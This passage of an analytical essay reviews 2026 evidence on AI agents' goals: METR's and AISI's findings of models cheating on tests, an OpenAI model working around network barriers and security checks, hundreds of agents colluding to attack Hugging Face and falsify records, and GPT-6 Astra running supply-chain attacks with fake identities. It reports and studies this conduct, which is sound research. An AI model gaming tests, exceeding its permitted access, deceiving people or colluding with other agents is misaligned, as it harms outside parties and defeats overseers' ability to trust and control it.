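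The two predictions don't directly contradict each other, because a model could rank outcomes consistently when asked and still be erratic on long tasks. Neither study examined what agents do when they have days to work and the means to affect other people's computers. Evidence on that came in 2026, mostly from tests that went wrong.

### Cheating on tests

A year earlier, the neuroscientist Christopher Summerfield and colleagues had warned about how to interpret such evidence. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), they compared claims that AI systems scheme against people with earlier claims that apes had learned language. In the 1970s, researchers reported impressive signing by a chimpanzee called Nim, but when his trainer Herbert Terrace studied the films, he concluded that Nim had largely been copying his teachers. Summerfield and colleagues ask AI researchers to rely less on anecdotes, include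 control conditions, state their theories clearly and avoid describing AI systems in mental terms that the evidence doesn't justify. They don't dismiss the possibility that AI systems scheme.

In June 2026, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reported on its attempt to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). A model's time horizon is the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task disallows. In one task, Sol extracted hidden code that revealed the expected answer, and in others it found ways to get information about hidden tests.

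Sol cheated so often that METR couldn't settle on a figure for its ability. Its time horizon was about 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours, with a very large margin of error, if it discarded the attempts that involved cheating. METR considered none of these figures robust.

A goal of passing the tests explains this behaviour better than a goal of writing good software, since the hidden answers are useful only for passing. The origin of that goal is less clear. METR's comparison with other models suggests that something about Sol made a difference, but METR also believes that the scaffold's prompts and a task's exact wording can affect how often a model cheats. METR would have to vary the prompts and wording for a single model to find out how much of the cheating they explain.

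In July, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from tests in which models have to break into simulated computers and find a hidden string of characters called a flag. Each task has rules about which methods and targets are allowed. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model sometimes tried to cheat, and that GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 12.6 per cent of tests. AISI reviewers read transcripts by hand to keep cheating from inflating its published results, and to the best of AISI's knowledge, no model has cheated in those results without being caught.

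The AISI figures are rates across many tests, so they address Summerfield and colleagues' complaint about anecdotes, but not, by themselves, the complaint about controls. A model that tries to cheat in one in eight tests might be pursuing a score, or it might misjudge what the rules allow when a task is unusually hard. Comparing the rates on easy and hard versions of the same task would help separate these explanations.

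METR found some reassurance in how openly Sol misbehaved. It reasoned that if OpenAI could detect and report cheating, OpenAI would probably also notice more dangerous tendencies, such as systematic attempts to gain power. METR said it might become more worried if future models showed much less bad behaviour, because they might have learned to avoid detection. In the invented example, the reviewer saw no cheating from either the weakest agent or the strongest. METR had also seen Sol reason about its test environment, and OpenAI had told METR about Sol's attempts to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour.

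METR's evaluation was not fully independent because OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication. METR reports that this review did not change its conclusions.

### Persistence and forgotten instructions

In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described problems with an internal model built to work by itself for very long periods. The model had disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. OpenAI attributed both the model's usefulness and its unwanted actions to its persistence.

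In one case, the model was working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. Under the competition's instructions, entrants submit results to a public website, and the model followed those instead. It spent an hour finding a way past a barrier that was supposed to keep it from reaching outside sites. Earlier models had been less persistent. They had failed to find a way through and given up on that part of the task.

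This resembles the change from the weakest agent to the middle one in the invented example. The older models may have had the same target but lacked the means to reach it. The comparison isn't clean, because OpenAI had also trained the new model differently. The conflicting instructions are enough to explain why the new model tried to publish the results, without any hidden goal, but they don't explain why it treated a barrier as something to overcome. An employee who had misread an instruction might also try to submit the work to the wrong website, but would probably ask someone after finding the site blocked.

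In another case, the model saw that other systems had private solutions to its problem and tried to recover them. When a security check blocked it, it found a way around the check. It explained what it was doing, both to the user and in its own reasoning. This openness is evidence against a plan to deceive the user, and fits better with a model that gave solving the problem too much weight relative to the restriction.

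OpenAI also found a cause that has little to do with goals. Its models became worse at remembering instructions as a run went on, and when OpenAI trained the model to remember them better, it followed them for longer. An agent on a long task is constantly reminded of its objective, because each failed test shows what remains to be done, but it may have read a rule about where to post the results only once, many hours earlier. If it forgot that rule, it would look more single-minded even though its goal had not changed.

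This finding is closer to a controlled test than the stories about individual runs, because OpenAI changed one ability and then saw the behaviour change. However, OpenAI didn't report how often the behaviour occurred, and it introduced other safeguards in the same period. Forgetting also can't explain why a model would identify a restriction and work around it.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The most detailed evidence about what AI agents were pursuing comes from an attack in July 2026 on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit one specified weakness in a program to retrieve a flag. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (*Brief independent investigation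 of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026) examined the agents' messages and about 1,300 records of their runs, including the reasoning the agents wrote before acting. Two of the investigators work for METR and the third for the research organisation Redwood Research.

The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its target programs cannot be attacked through the specified weakness. The agents that started looking for ways to cheat had mostly received these impossible tasks by accident. Within hours, they worked out how to produce the correct flags without attacking the programs.

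The agents could have submitted these flags for perfect scores, but they had read the benchmark's paper and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flags. OpenAI wasn't using any such check, but the agents spent days trying to deceive it, and they attacked Hugging Face largely because they hoped to find information there about how the scorer worked.

Their mistake helps us work out their goal. If they had wanted the flags, they would have stopped once they had them. If they had wanted to follow their instructions, they could have reported that the task was impossible. Instead, they acted as we would expect if they wanted the scorer to record a pass but were wrong about what it would accept.

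The agents' written reasons support the same conclusion. Wijk and colleagues had AI analysts classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour of recruitment, allowing several reasons per agent.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To get information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| To find a solution or records of other attempts | 89 |
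| To obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| To explore and see what turned up | 44 |
| To carry out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| To reset the program it had to attack | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

The main motive was understanding the scorer for about 60 of the 100, and finding solutions or other agents' records for about 30. The 66 agents that wanted infrastructure or credentials come closest here to Omohundro's drive for resources, and they wanted these things for a task that would last only days.

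The figures are less reliable than they look. The AI analysts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also ran about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack, while an unreleased OpenAI model ran the rest. Wijk and colleagues found that the analysts often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were studying, and the researchers had no time to check the classifications carefully. But the agents wrote openly about cheating and seemed uninterested in disguising their reasoning, even while they worked hard to falsify the record of their actions. This makes their reasoning more credible evidence of what guided them.

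A goal of passing their own tasks can't explain everything the agents did. Many shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and some volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own chances. One agent that still had a very large budget agreed to end its run early so the others could learn something about the scorer. It reasoned that its own chances were probably close to zero already, because it had seen a flag it shouldn't have seen. The LessWrong Wiki imagines a similar case, in which an AI destroys itself to help another AI with the same goal.

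The sacrifice would make sense if the agents wanted as many passes as possible for the whole group. They may also have simply been following orders, since they received requests and assignments from one another. One researcher noted that the agents had been trained to collaborate in some circumstances, and a habit of cooperating could have carried over to a case where the group was doing something forbidden. The investigation didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training, so we can't tell from it which of these explanations is right.

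The agents had substituted the score for their assigned task. A reader of *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, an essay by one of the investigators, suggested that the system was trying very hard to complete its task and that communication and concealment had become useful ways to do so. This is right about how the agents came to use communication and concealment. But the instructions stated that only the specified weakness counted, so the agents were no longer pursuing the task they had received.

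The faulty test led many agents to look for another way to pass and gave them the opportunity to meet, but it doesn't explain why they carried on when they knew they were out of bounds. One agent noted that attacking outside systems was beyond the intended scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Of the 533 agents active on the message board during the main part of the attack, more than 90 per cent quickly joined in. At least one refused because it considered the activity malicious, and another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher. A handful considered alerting people, but none tried.

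The report has over a thousand records, so it is far more than an anecdote, but it lacks the control that Summerfield and colleagues ask for. The investigators studied agents that had used the message board, so they couldn't compare them with similar agents that never found it. OpenAI could run the same model on a version of the benchmark without the impossible tasks. If the agents stayed within the rules, the impossible tasks would explain much of their earlier behavior. If they still looked for ways to deceive the scorer, a goal learned in training would be a more likely explanation.

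Confirming that a system has an implicit goal would require access to its training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to examine whether specific reinforcement-learning runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether a developer's proposed remedies would address the cause.

### Attacks outside the test

In 2026, AISI was comparing two simulated networks when it found that some agents had acted against real people and organisations on the internet. By then it had tested seven models on the networks over 122 runs. OpenAI counts 19 such events, two of which involved GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the others involved Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.

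The test conditions made an incident more likely. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block requests for cyberattacks. The programmer Simon Willison was not at all surprised that the agents then attacked real targets. Mistakes in the set-up had also led some agents to conclude wrongly that their task could not be solved within the permitted networks.

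But the instructions identified the networks the agents could attack and named several systems as off limits. According to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*, AISI thinks nearly impossible tasks push models towards more creative and more transgressive methods, but this doesn't fully explain what happened. AISI described the agents' deception, which nobody had told them to engage in, as a by-product of pursuing the task. If that is right, deceiving people was an instrumental goal. The incident provides no evidence that the models valued deception for its own sake.

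AISI next studied this kind of behaviour in a simulation, where no real systems were at risk. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) describes the results, which AISI published in September. A supply-chain attack plants harmful code in software that other people will use. In 29.2 per cent of runs, GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack against targets outside the scope of its test. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 per cent and the older GPT-5.5 in none. Astra also invented identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

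Of the cases from 2026, this one comes closest to meeting Summerfield and colleagues' standard. AISI compared three models, reported rates, and then changed the instructions to test whether Astra had misunderstood its limits. Even when the instructions stated that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target. Unclear instructions may therefore account for some of the attacks, but not all.

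The main weakness is that Astra may have realised it was in a simulation. A model that treats the situation as a game could attack pretend targets and leave real ones alone. AISI thinks Astra might attempt the same thing outside a simulation, partly because models had done so in earlier incidents.

Astra often asked for permission before it attacked, which the two older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. The requests suggest that permission mattered to it in some way, since an agent indifferent to its instructions would have had no reason to ask, though an agent that wanted an excuse to continue might also ask. A clear refusal would be a better test, because only an agent that cared about permission would then stop.

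We can apply the bias and variance formula to these rates by treating each completed attack as an error of 1. Variance then makes up about 94 per cent of Sol's error and 71 per cent of Astra's. By this measure, the failures of Astra, the more capable model, were more systematic, although most of its runs still contained no completed attack. This is one kind of failure in one simulation, so it doesn't overturn the broader results in *The Hot Mess of AI* or show that Astra was less obedient in general.

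The rise from 6.3 to 29.2 per cent could reflect greater willingness to attack, greater ability to finish an attack, or both. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (December 2026) reported a test that suggests ability may be part of the explanation. AISI told models to gain control of a well-defended simulated network. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed, taking a median of 42.6 hours, and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time in a median of 15.4 hours.

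AISI assigned the models the goal of breaking in, so the December test doesn't reveal an implicit one. A mistake in the set-up also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended, and no human defenders were watching. But the test shows how much better the newer models had become at finishing a long attack.

Suppose Sol and Astra had each started an unsanctioned attack in 35 per cent of the September runs. If Astra finished 83 per cent of its attacks and Sol finished 18 per cent, Astra would have completed an attack in about 29 per cent of runs and Sol in about 6 per cent, even though both were equally willing to attack. AISI found that Astra also engaged in other unsanctioned activities more often than the older models, so ability is unlikely to be the whole explanation. To separate ability from willingness, researchers would need to count how often each model starts an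 attack as well as how often it completes one.
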